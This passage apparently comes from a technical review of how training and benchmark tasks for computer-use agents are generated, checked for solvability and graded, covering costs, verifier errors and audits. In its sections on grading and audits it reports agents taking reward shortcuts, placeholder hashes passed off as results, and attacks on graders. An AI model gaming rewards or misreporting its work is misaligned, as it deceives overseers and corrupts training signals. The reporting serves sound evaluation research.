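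Each subtask starts from the actual state the previous one left, so it can build on a file that exists. The merged instruction is new, and a task can enter the collection without any agent having completed it from that instruction. Some of the fall from 18% to 4% could therefore come from instructions that leave out too much, although human raters found most tasks in a sample feasible.

Since the levels share their opening subtasks, a mistake in the first subtask affects all six. When the team altered successful attempts so that they narrowly failed, for instance by saving a file under an almost correct name, the model that judges the subtasks still accepted 12% of them. When the model misses a mistake, the instruction describes one result while the recorded trajectory shows another, which is bad for a student that learns by imitation. The step that rewrites a partly failed subtask to match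 what happened can also produce tasks that are solvable but that nobody would want done. If the agent only got as far as opening the wrong menu, for example, opening that menu could become part of the goal.

### ClawEnvKit: from a written request to a task

A developer may also want tasks for which no seed exists. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from a written request, such as one for ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty. The tasks are for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that uses email, calendars and other services.

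A model first breaks the request into actions the agent must perform, objects that must exist and rules the agent must obey. A second step produces the instruction, the list of tools, the data and the scoring. A validator then checks the format, for example that the scoring weights add up to one and that no safety rule forbids an action the scoring requires. It also checks that every action, object and rule from the request appears in the task. Finally, a language model judges, in a single call, whether the task is feasible. If a candidate fails, the system retries up to three times before dropping it.

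The team made 1,040 tasks this way. The tasks reuse 15 imitation services from Claw-Eval, a benchmark whose tasks people wrote, but their instructions, data and scoring are new. The validator doesn't run a reference solution or a trial attempt, and one of the team's own examples shows the risk of not running anything. The task is to restore a corrupted SQLite database from its journal, a file of recent changes. The sandbox contains only a text file with recovery instructions and details of the database, so there is apparently no database to restore. A model reading the instruction could easily judge the task feasible, but trying the recovery once would have exposed the problem.

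These tasks have no parent task from which to inherit errors, but all tasks that use the same imitation service share its faults. The team examined 52 attempts in which agents made many tool calls but scored badly. In 43 of them, the agent had used a wrong parameter name, which the team counts as the agent's own error. That may be right, but if a service's description left the names unclear, the same fault would recur in every task that uses the service.

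### What a generated task costs

Published costs are hard to compare because they cover different things. *ClawEnvKit* reports $80 in model fees for its 1,040 tasks, or about 8 cents per accepted task, and describes this as 13,800 times cheaper than human work. At the team's estimate of two hours per human-written task, that ratio implies a wage of about $530 an hour, so the saving is probably smaller than claimed, though surely still large.

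*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher cost of $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task for desktop and scientific software. Its candidates must pass rule-based checks, a review by a language model and a test in a running container. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports its usage in tokens, the units of text that models process. It used 206 million tokens for 51,566 candidates, or about 4,000 each. This count covers building the environments, but not writing the individual tasks or deciding which to accept.

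| System | Published cost | Unit | What the unit had to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CrossEnv* | About 4,000 tokens | Candidate | Nothing yet |
| AutoGym | $2 to $4 | Task in a batch of 50 | Unclear; 86% of tasks survived repair |
| *ClawEnvKit* | About $0.08 | Accepted task | Checks of the text and one feasibility judgement |
| Recursive synthesis | About $0.05 | Passed task | The solution passes the verifier in a fresh sandbox |
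| ScaleCUA | $0.93 to $1.01 | Accepted task | Rules, a model's review and a test in a container |
| AgentSynth | $0.60 | Trajectory | A model's judgement of each subtask |

Even within a row, the unit can be unclear. AgentSynth gives $0.60 as the cost per trajectory in one place and per task in another. If it is per trajectory, the cost per task could be much lower, because one chain of six subtasks can supply tasks at six levels. AutoGym's figure is based on a cost of $100 to $200 for a batch of 50 tasks. If those 50 include the 14% that failed and were discarded, each surviving task cost about $2.30 to $4.70.

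Strict acceptance raises the cost per accepted task in two ways, because the developer pays for the tests and also for the candidates that fail them. If writing a candidate costs $g$, testing it costs $f$, and a share $a$ of candidates pass, the cost per accepted task is

$$C = \frac{g + f}{a}$$

Suppose writing a candidate task costs 10 cents, a launch check costs 2 cents, and 80% of candidates pass. Each accepted task then costs 15 cents. If every candidate also needs a $1 trial attempt and only half pass both checks, each accepted task costs $2.24, even though the cost of writing hasn't changed.

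The cost per task in ScaleCUA depends on which tasks are counted. Its pipeline produced over 24,000 tasks, which the paper calls "verifiable tasks" in one place and "candidate tasks" in another. Nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter and entered the pool for RL. If the cost of about $1 per task applies to the 24,000, each task in the pool cost about $8.

A later user can also apply a stricter standard than the developer did. When Noronha and colleagues generated 300 tasks with Agent World Model for comparison, they kept 217 after checking the verifiers and environments by hand. In the audit for *T1*, 5,902 of 15,000 recursively generated tasks passed the first round. At that rate, the 5 cents per task becomes about 13 cents per accepted task, excluding the cost of the audit and of repairing rejected tasks.

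The price depends on how a task is checked, as well as how strictly. Recursive synthesis runs a complete solution and still costs less than ClawEnvKit, which runs none. Replaying a script of commands is cheap, but having an agent work out the solution from the instruction can cost far more. On Gym-Anything's hardest tasks, which often take hundreds of steps, Gemini 3 Flash cost about $16 per attempt with no spending limit, around 200 times the cost of generating a whole task with ClawEnvKit.

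## Solvability: what running a task can prove

A task is solvable if some sequence of actions, using only the controls the agent will have, leads from its start state to a result that the verifier accepts. To be useful for training, the task must also give the agent enough information to find such a sequence. A single genuine success proves that a task is solvable, because only one working sequence has to exist. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a task is unsolvable, because the task may be broken or the solver may have been too weak or unlucky.

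Because full attempts by an agent are expensive, developers combine them with cheaper tests.

### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The environment starts | A program that crashes on launch | Files or records that the task needs are missing |
| 2. The start state fits the instruction | Missing data, the wrong opening screen | The task is already complete, or a function fails later on |
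| 3. The verifier fails the untouched environment | A task that needs no work | The verifier rejects every attempt |
| 4. A reference solution passes | An unreachable goal, a verifier that rejects everything | The solution relied on something left over from the build |
| 5. The solution passes again after a reset | Leftover files, results that vary from run to run | The instruction omits something that only the builder knew |
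| 6. An independent solver succeeds from the instruction alone | An instruction too vague to act on | The verifier also accepts wrong attempts |

The third test checks that the task can be failed. Without it, successes in the later tests mean little. In the October-flights task, for example, a leftover answer file would let even an agent that did nothing pass. The test needs only one run of the verifier and no agent.

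A task that passes the sixth test still has to pass the fifth. RL needs many attempts from the same state, and one success by an independent solver doesn't show what state the next attempt will start in.

Some published figures sound stronger than the tests behind them. ScaleCUA's container test is a dry run in which an agent checks whether the goal is reachable. Lv and colleagues report that 94.5% of the judge functions (the verifiers) execute, but a function that returns 0 for every attempt also executes, and it makes its task unsolvable. When human experts checked ten trajectories per application, the functions' verdicts matched theirs in 82.5% of cases. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a defect rate, but the agreement rate is closer to what a developer needs to know.

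### Replays and independent attempts

*CrossEnv* combines the last three tests. Its tasks span several services. For example, an agent may have to book a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. Because the services were built separately, their data can conflict, and the same hotel may have different addresses in the booking and navigation services. The system reconciles the records, then plans a sequence of actions and executes it, revising the data and the plan if something fails. The sequence that works becomes the reference solution.

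The system then resets all the services and replays the solution, which must give the same results and pass every rule in the verifier. This shows that the task can be solved. Finally, agents make five independent attempts with only the instruction and the tools. The task stays in the collection if at least two attempts pass, which shows that an agent can find a solution.

The team later sampled 100 of the retained tasks, and all 100 reference solutions ran and passed. This adds little evidence, since a task could enter the collection only if its reference solution had already run and passed.

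*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents know when to give up, so it needs both solvable and unsolvable tasks. An independent solver must complete each solvable task using only the public tools, which every later agent will also have. This restriction matters because a builder can often write to the database directly, and a solution that does so doesn't show that an agent without that access could complete the task. The solver's trajectory then serves as the reference solution, so one run supplies the evidence for both the fourth and the sixth test.

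The system next alters the environment to make an unsolvable twin with the same instruction. To prove that the twin is unsolvable, the builder has to rule out every way of completing the task. Suppose the twin of the flights task made the output folder read-only in the file manager. An agent might still save the file from a command line. HERA therefore has a model look for such unintended routes before it applies a change. A failure to find one is weaker evidence of unsolvability than a successful run is of solvability. The team also reviewed the 60 pairs in its test set by hand.

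Some direct evidence supports separating the tester from the builder. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs real websites as local copies. The paper compares 229 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair from the agent that built the copy and the other from a verifier working in a separate context. The builder's own checks had passed in 219 pairs, but the verifier found discrepancies, backed by evidence from the original site, in 39. In one case, the builder's check of images and other resources had passed although some of them were broken. However, the comparison is loose because only one of the 39 pairs strictly matched both reports to the same version of the copy. A discrepancy with the original also doesn't necessarily make a task unsolvable.

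### The five gates of WildAWM

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, describe WildAWM, a system that generates the websites, services and files on an imaginary person's computer, along with tasks that use them. Agents attempt each candidate task six times, three times with a hint and three times without. The agents come from 18 combinations of three models and six harnesses (a harness is the program that connects a model to its tools). A task must pass five gates:

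- the verifier fails the untouched environment;
- at least one of the six attempts succeeds, and every successful attempt uses all the interfaces that the task is supposed to require;
- the verifier, a language model and an agent that inspects the final environment agree about all six attempts;
- at least one of the three attempts without a hint fails, since otherwise the task is too easy;
- the inspecting agent keeps to the verifier's verdict after somebody claims the opposite and asks it to look again.

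A candidate that fails goes back to the generator with the evidence. About 53% of candidates were eventually accepted, which left 341 tasks.

When a task passes the second gate only because an agent solved it with a hint, the success doesn't show that the instruction is sufficient on its own. In one accepted task, an audio-visual technician needs surge protectors for a sports bar. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, write a script that ranks products from three files, and choose between two products that differ only in their photographs. It then has to put the right one in a shopping cart, write a note and tell a colleague. All three attempts without a hint failed, and one of the three with a hint succeeded. Like a reference solution, that success shows that there is a way to complete the task that the verifier accepts.

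Across all tasks, the success rate was 21.3% without hints and 45.6% with them. Wang and colleagues later ran a larger test with 24 combinations of model and harness, apparently without hints, and every task was solved by at least one combination. This is much better evidence that the instructions are sufficient.

The team also generated training data with each gate removed in turn and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the resulting trajectories. With all five gates, the model averaged 31.9% across three outside benchmarks and the team's own validation tasks. Removing the solvability gate lowered the average to 29.3%, the smallest loss of the five. Removing the test on the untouched environment lowered it to 24.1%.

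These results are hard to interpret. The solvability gate led to an average of 1.16 revisions per accepted task, and the untouched-environment gate to only 0.05. A gate that so rarely changed anything is unlikely to be worth nearly eight points, so some of the differences are probably noise. Imitation may also be fairly tolerant of unsolvable tasks, because a failed trajectory can still contain many sensible steps. The ablation doesn't show what would happen in RL.

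### Searching for routes through 500 websites

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many generated tasks are impossible, repaired them, and trained a learner on the results. They had language models generate 500 websites in six domains, including shopping, banking and healthcare. The sites had 15 to 30 pages each and 6,842 tasks in total.

Before repair, sites averaged 12.4 defects each, 4.9 of which blocked a task. The team sorted defects into four kinds. A structural defect is a broken link or an unreachable page. A semantic defect is invalid content, such as "TBD" where a price should be. A consistency defect is a contradiction, such as a product that costs $49 in a list and $59 on its own page. A feasibility defect is a missing or unusable step, such as an "Add to cart" button that doesn't respond.

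One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked normal, but the site had no working route to the cart, and the mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The "Add to cart" button changed the display but not the cart's contents. No agent could have passed, because the verifier checked for an order with the status "placed" and no button on the site could produce one.

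Zhang and colleagues call a task feasible if a sequence of at most $H_{\max}$ actions completes it:

$$\exists\, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1},\ H \le H_{\max}: \quad s_{k+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_k, a_k), \quad C(s_H) = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ gives the state that follows an action, and $C$ is the verifier's condition for success. A program searches for such a sequence by trying every available action from the start state, then from each new state it reaches, until it meets the condition or runs out of steps. The search found a sequence for only 48.6% of the original tasks.

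When a search of this kind finds nothing, that is stronger evidence than a solver's failure, because the search doesn't depend on good judgement. It is practical here because a generated page offers a short list of possible actions. In a real desktop program, an agent can click anywhere and type anything, so nobody can try every sequence. (The paper is also not entirely consistent about its method. One appendix describes GPT-4 proposing a sequence of actions and the system checking it, which is closer to an ordinary solver's attempt.)

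Language models and fixed rules then look for defects, and the system repairs them in order of severity and dependence, rechecking the affected pages after each repair. After three rounds, the average number of defects had fallen from 12.4 to 4.2, and the share of feasible tasks had risen to 90.7%. In the end, the average was 3.3 defects, 0.7 of them blocking, and 94.8% of tasks were feasible. The process took about 18 minutes per site.

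Many of these repairs change the environment to suit the task. If a workflow lacks a checkout button, the system adds one. That is reasonable for an invented shop, but with real software the developer has to change the task instead.

An obvious weakness of the 94.8% figure is that the same check guided the repairs. The team therefore wrote a second search program, with separate code for listing actions and a different search order. It found 92.9% of 720 tasks feasible. Team members also replayed 240 tasks themselves and could complete 91.7%.

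The false-feasible rate is the share of tasks that passed the first check but failed both later ones. It was 12.4% for the original sites and 2.3% after repair. (The number of defects per site is also 12.4, by coincidence.) Because a task counts only if both later checks reject it, the true rate of wrongly approved tasks could be somewhat higher. Still, the three methods gave results within about three points of one another, which is good evidence that most of the repaired tasks work.

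Simpler methods did worse, and one of them had a surprising effect on people:

| Checks before repair | Defects per site | Feasible tasks | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| The full method | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The fixed rules checked for problems such as broken links, unreachable pages and invalid database fields. They lowered the number of defects and slightly raised the share of feasible tasks, but human success fell by nearly ten points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The rules rarely raised false alarms, but they found only 39% of the defects in a sample that the team had labelled by hand, and 28% of the repairs either failed or created another critical defect. Some repairs may therefore have broken tasks that people could previously complete.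 After these repairs, the search found a route for 53% of tasks, but people completed only 27%. A reference solution can't replace an independent solver, because a route can exist that nobody would find.

### What impossible tasks did to a small learner

The team trained a small policy with PPO on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others. At each step $k$ it received the reward

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,\Delta\Psi_k - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

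The first term is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. $\Delta\Psi_k$ is the change in the weighted share of intermediate conditions met, such as having the right product in the cart. $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejects an attempted change to its data. The last term is a small penalty for every step.

On an impossible task, the policy can never earn the first term, but it is still penalized for every step. It may also lose 0.2 for pressing the correct button if a fault in the site makes the update fail. Training can then discourage an action that would be right on a working site.

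With the full method, the policy completed 58.7% of tasks on the held-out sites. When the team left out the feasibility check, the share of feasible tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6%, and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5%. This was the largest loss from removing any single component. The number of defects per site rose only from 3.3 to 4.9, so counting defects would have been a poor way to detect the problem.

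A further experiment supports this conclusion. The team put specific defects back into repaired sites and trained a new policy on each version. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and conditions that could never be met did the most damage, although faulty content was more common in the original sites. A developer with a limited budget should probably look for defects that prevent task completion before fixing placeholder text.

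Some of the benefit carried over to benchmarks that others had built. On a subset of WebArena, success was 12.4% after training on unrepaired sites, 14.7% after training on repaired sites with a reward only for completion, and 18.6% with the full, more detailed reward. The difference between the first two is about the size of the margins of error. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 29.6%, 37.2% and 43.8%. So repair seems to help by itself, but the full reward accounts for a good part of the total gain.

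It is uncertain how far this applies to the agents most developers train. The policy had fewer than 10 million parameters and chose from a list of valid actions on each page. A language model with billions of parameters starts with information about what a checkout page is for, so a few bad experiences may not change its behavior so easily. The training method matters too. In GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, an impossible task gives every rollout a score of 0, so the rewards produce no gradient and the task only wastes compute. All the training sites were also synthetic, with far fewer functions than real software has.

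### Broken tasks and hard tasks look alike

A developer who works with real programs usually can't search every route and has to rely on solvers, which can leave it unknown whether many tasks are solvable. In Gym-Anything, at least about four in five training tasks have no recorded success after up to four attempts by the teacher.

Most of the tasks could still be sound. If every task were sound and the teacher had a 5.4% chance of passing on each attempt, about 80% of the tasks would have no success after four attempts, since $0.946^4 \approx 0.80$. The same result could come from a collection in which many tasks were impossible and the rest fairly easy, and the number of accepted trajectories can't distinguish the two. This hardly matters for distillation, because the student imitates only the successes, but anyone who uses the whole collection for RL or as a benchmark needs to know which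 case they have.

The simplest response is to drop every task that solvers fail, and this removes hard tasks along with broken ones. If a solver passes a sound task with probability $p$, and the rule requires at least $m$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, the chance that the task survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If the solver passes a sound task 20% of the time, it fails both of two attempts with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so a rule requiring one pass in two attempts rejects the task 64% of the time. CrossEnv requires two passes in five attempts. The chance of no passes is 0.328 and the chance of exactly one is 0.410, so this rule keeps the task only 26% of the time.

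| Solver's pass rate on a sound task | Kept by "1 in 2" | Kept by "1 in 6" | Kept by "2 in 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 2% |
| 20% | 36% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 81% |
| 80% | 96% | over 99% | 99% |

Suppose 1,000 candidate tasks include 200 broken ones, 400 hard ones that the solver passes 20% of the time, and 400 easy ones that it passes 80% of the time. The two-in-five rule keeps about 105 hard tasks and 397 easy ones. It removes all the broken tasks, assuming that the verifier never passes a failed attempt, but about 60% of the tasks it discards are sound. The share of hard tasks falls from half of the sound candidates to about a fifth of the tasks kept.

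More attempts help distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, up to a point. In the same collection, a task has about a 60% chance of being broken after five failed attempts in a row, and a 98% chance after twenty. These figures assume that hard tasks have a pass rate of 20%. If the rate were 1%, twenty attempts at a sound task would all fail 82% of the time. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads an instruction once will often misread it again. Ten failures by one model can therefore be weaker evidence that a task is broken than ten failures by different models.

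WildAWM shows that one agent's repeated failure at a task doesn't prove the task is unsolvable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 33 validation tasks eight times and failed every attempt on nine of them (27.3%). At least one other agent had solved each of those nine. A developer who used GPT-6 Astra as the only filter would have discarded them.

Asking the solver whether a task is impossible isn't a reliable alternative. On HERA's test set, GPT-5.6 Luna with a basic harness failed to complete 31.7% of the solvable tasks and failed to stop properly on 38.3% of the unsolvable ones. After Luo and colleagues improved the harness, these rates fell to 23.3% and 16.7%, but the solver's judgment would still be a poor basis for deleting tasks.

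### Evidence for tasks that solvers fail

A reference solution addresses the selection effect most directly, because it can show that a task is solvable even if every solver fails. CrossEnv runs its five attempts only after a replay has passed, so if the solvers then fail, either the task is hard or the instruction leaves something out. The two-in-five rule discards the task in both cases. A developer who wanted to keep more hard tasks could review the failed ones and keep those whose instructions are complete.

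A reference solution is difficult to get when a task is hard even for its builder. Sometimes the process of building the task produces one. In the Android Studio task, the files from before the builder planted the bugs are a solution, and running the build and the verifier on them would have supplied the check missing from the log. Recursive synthesis has a similar benefit because the solution is written before the instruction. Both methods, however, limit the kinds of task a developer can make.

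One compromise is to run agents with and without a hint. If they succeed only with the hint, a reviewer can look at what it added. The task is sound and hard if the hint supplied a strategy, such as comparing the product photographs, but the instruction is faulty if the hint supplied a missing fact, such as which of two customers the user meant.

A stronger solver also keeps many hard tasks from being discarded. If its pass rate on a task is 70% instead of 20%, the two-in-five rule keeps the task 97% of the time instead of 26%. Using several different models helps for a similar reason. In WildAWM's larger test, the three open models together solved just over 95% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved the rest. But strong solvers are expensive on long tasks, and a lab training the strongest model may have no better solver to use. The tasks its best model always fails are then the hardest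 for it to check, and some of them may be the ones needed to train the next model.

ScaleCUA splits failed tasks into easier ones. Its generator finds the first step at which the agent departed from the goal and turns the intermediate goals into separate tasks, each with its own start state and verifier. This can work whether the original task was hard or broken, because a task that becomes impossible at step 30 may contain several sound tasks before that point. Each new task still needs its own tests, since its start state and verifier may have errors.

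## Correct grading: what verifiers accept and reject

A reference solution tests a verifier on a single good attempt, but in training the verifier also has to grade attempts that nobody foresaw. It can accept a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative).

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a false positive in a suite of tasks in which agents rebuild old software. A minimal program passed every hidden check on a task that seemed to require solving partial differential equations. The team concluded that the task tests whether an agent can deliver a program with the specified interface, not whether it can solve the equations.

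*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example of a false negative. In a banking task, the solver has to submit a card application and record a closure reason. It may also look up the customer's past disputes, which doesn't change any records. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools omitted this lookup. The verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions in the test.

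Some false negatives come from hidden requirements, which the verifier enforces but the instruction never states. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found generated tasks whose verifiers compare an output file byte by byte. They reject a file that has different spacing after its separators or lists its entries in another order, even though the instruction specifies neither. A developer can fix this by adding the rule to the instruction or loosening the check.

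### Gym-Anything's checklist

In Gym-Anything, a coding agent first collects what Aggarwal and colleagues call privileged information, meaning facts that the verifier may use but the solver never sees. Most of it comes from the setup scripts. For example, a script that loads SkyHigh Surveyors' two October flights also determines that the correct total is 135 minutes. For public datasets, a model searches the web to confirm values such as the location of a tumour in a scan. Because a false answer key is worse than none, the prompt for this step forbids unconfirmed values.

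A model then turns the instruction and the privileged information into a checklist of five to eight items worth 100 points in total. Each item must cover something the instruction requires and be visible in screenshots. The October-flights task has five items: find the operator's flight plans, pick out the October ones, view their times, create the report file and save the correct total. Three or four additional integrity items check whether the agent did the work in the intended program instead of bypassing it.

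A vision model, by default Gemini 3 Flash, examines screenshots of the attempt and judges each item. The score of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$V(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any integrity item fails} \\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cdot \mathrm{VLM}(\tau, c_i, \mathcal{I}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_i$ is a checklist item, $w_i$ is its number of points and $\mathcal{I}$ is the privileged information. The term $\mathrm{VLM}(\tau, c_i, \mathcal{I})$ is 1 if the vision model marks the item complete and 0 if not, although the team's prompt also allows half points. Suppose saving the correct total is worth 40 points and the other four items are worth 15 each. An agent that finds the right flights but gets the total wrong scores 60 and fails, because only a score of 100 counts as a pass.

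Without the privileged information, the vision model would have to work out the total from the screenshots. But if the extracted facts in the answer key are wrong, a model that follows them can reject every correct attempt. The model also receives only the first three screenshots, the last three and every third one in between, or about 70 images from a 200-step attempt, so it can miss an error that appears only in a skipped screenshot. The screenshots may also never show the contents of a file that the agent saved without reopening.

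### Agreement with human judgement

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three kinds of verifier with human annotators on 60 randomly chosen attempts by Gemini 3 Flash. The checklist agreed with the annotators on 93.3% of the attempts (56 of 60). A vision model that gave a single pass-or-fail verdict agreed on 81.7% (49), and model-written scripts that inspected the end state agreed on 43.3% (26). On individual checklist items, agreement was 90.9%.

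The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the checklist's figure runs from about 84% to 97%. Gemini 3 Flash was both the solver and the default judge, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checklist grades other agents.

Raw agreement is also hard to interpret when most attempts fail. On the full test set, Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of tasks. If the 60 attempts were similar, a verifier that rejected everything would have agreed with the annotators about 77% of the time, which makes 81.7% look much less impressive. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

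$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "pass". A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If the annotators and the verifiers all passed 22.6% of attempts, $p_e$ would be about 0.65. The checklist's $\kappa$ would then be roughly 0.81 and the single verdict's roughly 0.48, so the checklist's advantage is probably larger than the percentages suggest.

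The scripts graded less accurately than if they had rejected every attempt. Only about 14 of the 60 attempts would have been successes, so wrongly rejected successes can explain at most about 14 of the scripts' 34 disagreements. In the rest, the scripts must have passed failed attempts or returned no usable verdict.

The integrity items have a weaker record than the checklist. The team reviewed the integrity flags from about 3,000 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 21 flags on attempts that scored above 75, 15 were correct and 6 were false alarms. In one correctly flagged attempt, the agent used Autopsy, a digital forensics program. It did the investigation properly and scored 87.5, but it filled its report with the same placeholder hash for nearly every file, even though the real hashes were on its screen. In a typical false alarm, from a lower-scoring attempt involving an Oracle database,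 the agent never produced the required report, and the vision model marked it down for dishonesty because the report contained no computed figures.

In 18 of the 21 cases, the attempt had already failed on the ordinary checklist. The other three had perfect scores, and all three flags were false alarms. So the integrity items caught no undeserved passes in this sample, and the zero rule, applied literally, would have failed three good attempts, a small share of the roughly 800 successful runs. But the team reviewed only flagged attempts, so it is unknown how many shortcuts the vision model missed.

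### Why model-written scripts fail

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the scripts failed mainly because they couldn't parse the data formats in the end state. A model can easily make this mistake when it writes a verifier without access to a finished attempt, because it has to assume how the program will save its results.

Yin and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale. They had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and tested the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks on the grading. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. They did best on tasks that only require the right tool calls, where they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average. On tasks where the verifier must check the state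 of an environment, which are closer to computer use, they accepted an average of 27.7%.

Most of the false rejections, 87.9% to 96.0% in the records of nine models, came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task, rather than from strict but basically sound verifiers. A verifier that rejects everything never accepts a cheating solution, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct one.

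The models could test their draft verifiers, but they often used test solutions that made the same mistaken assumption as the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrote a verifier for a booking cancellation task that required the raw text of each tool call to be in a particular format. The model's test supplied only calls that had already been parsed, so the test never ran the format check, and the finished verifier rejected all seven valid solutions. In other cases, the model submitted a verifier that had not accepted any complete solution in testing.

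Doing the task before writing its verifier can prevent grading errors. In a retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the required exchange in the environment and built its verifier around the resulting state, which it had recorded. The verifier accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. With a different harness, the same model relied on an expected exchange that it had never successfully executed, and its verifier accepted none of the valid solutions.

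### Why developers still use scripts

Despite these results, many pipelines use scripts. A script can read the actual file or database, while a vision model sees only screenshots. It also takes little compute and usually grades the same end state the same way. A developer can test it on attempts known to be right or wrong, and any fix then applies to all later rollouts. Aggarwal and colleagues say that scripts vetted by hand for each task would complement their checklist, which they concede may be open to manipulation.

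Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to get better scripts from a model that sees neither a reference solution nor any attempts. They gave an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier would receive, a library of 19,603 domain rules and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that each check should be as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong. An automatic probe then runs the script. If the script crashes or accepts work known to be wrong, such as the untouched start state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

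With the same underlying model, these scripts agreed with the official verdicts better than scripts from seven other coding agents on all four benchmarks that ran the work. On a customer-service benchmark, $\kappa$ was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it was 0.47 compared with 0.39, which is still poor for a verifier that assigns rewards. The remaining errors were mainly rejections of correct work, which makes sense because the probe tests only wrong work.

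A pipeline with a reference solution can run the missing test, as recursive synthesis does for every task, but one accepted solution isn't enough. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 verifier defects, of which 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives. The team therefore added a test that solves every case by the method the specification prescribes and measures the resulting error. If the verifier requires a smaller error than this, an agent that follows the instruction will fail.

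Testing a verifier on wrong attempts matters as much as testing it on correct ones. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted all 45 valid trajectories but at first detected only 57% to 80% of planted errors. After its developers used corrupted trajectories to find and fix the gaps, it detected 98% of the errors in 44 corrupted variants. The 98% may overstate how well it detects errors if the same kinds of corruption guided the fixes.

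For the October-flights task, a reasonable test set would include two files that the verifier should accept, one containing "135" and one containing "135 minutes", and two that it should reject, an empty file and one whose total includes a distractor flight. No agent has to attempt the task, so testing the verifier this way takes little compute.

### Audits of generated tasks

For *T1*, Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 recursively generated terminal tasks that had already passed their sandbox tests. The model scored each task on eight weighted dimensions, with the largest weight (20%) on how well the instruction and verifier matched. Tasks were rejected outright if they had a hidden requirement, leaked tests, a shortcut in the solution, or a verifier too weak to confirm the goal.

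The first pass accepted 5,902 tasks (39%), rated 3,251 borderline (22%) and rejected 5,847 (39%). The rejection rate includes more than grading errors, because some of the faults concerned the solution or the task's training value. The ratings also came from a single model, which may have been too harsh or too lenient. Still, the rejections suggest that many tasks have problems that a successful run of the reference solution doesn't reveal.

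The team then repaired 6,875 tasks by changing only their instructions and audited them again. This is a sensible way to fix hidden requirements, because it leaves the tested solution and verifier unchanged. Recursive synthesis probably produces many hidden requirements, since its verifiers grow faster than its instructions. But a better instruction can't fix a verifier that accepts bad work. The accepted and repaired tasks total at most 12,777, so at least 2,223 of the 15,000 tasks in the final training set must have been added some other way.

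Huang and colleagues generated tasks to diagnose why agents fail, and they published figures for both automatic and human checks. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the execution test rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because doing nothing passed. A separate agent, which could read the files but not change them, then rejected 638 of the 1,102 that remained. Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. In 323 rounds the verifier didn't check the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed an unstated requirement. (A round could have several faults.)

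Here, undeserved passes were more common than hidden requirements, whereas the software-revival team found 24 false negatives and only 2 false positives. Part of the difference may come from how people look for defects, because a correct solution that fails is easier to notice than an undeserved pass, which looks like any other success unless someone checks it.

The researchers also checked a random sample of 20 finished environments by hand. One had a wrong expected answer and five others had an ambiguous output format, so six (30%) were flawed. All 20 had passed both the execution test and the review, so neither filter comes close to catching every flaw. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%.

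In nine audited environments, every tested agent failed but the reference solution passed, so the tasks were solvable. The failures may still be unfair, because a hidden requirement that only the builder's solution meets would produce the same results. This is less worrying because the researchers classified 940 failures and attributed only 1.9% to formatting problems and 95.0% to substantive mistakes. An ambiguous format apparently affects many environments but determines the outcome of few attempts.

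### How one developer screens its tasks

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company screened tasks for a large RL run. It collected several million tasks from open repositories, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. The company defines a high-quality task as one with no noise in its rewards. It also removed tasks of unsuitable difficulty, so the share discarded isn't a defect rate.

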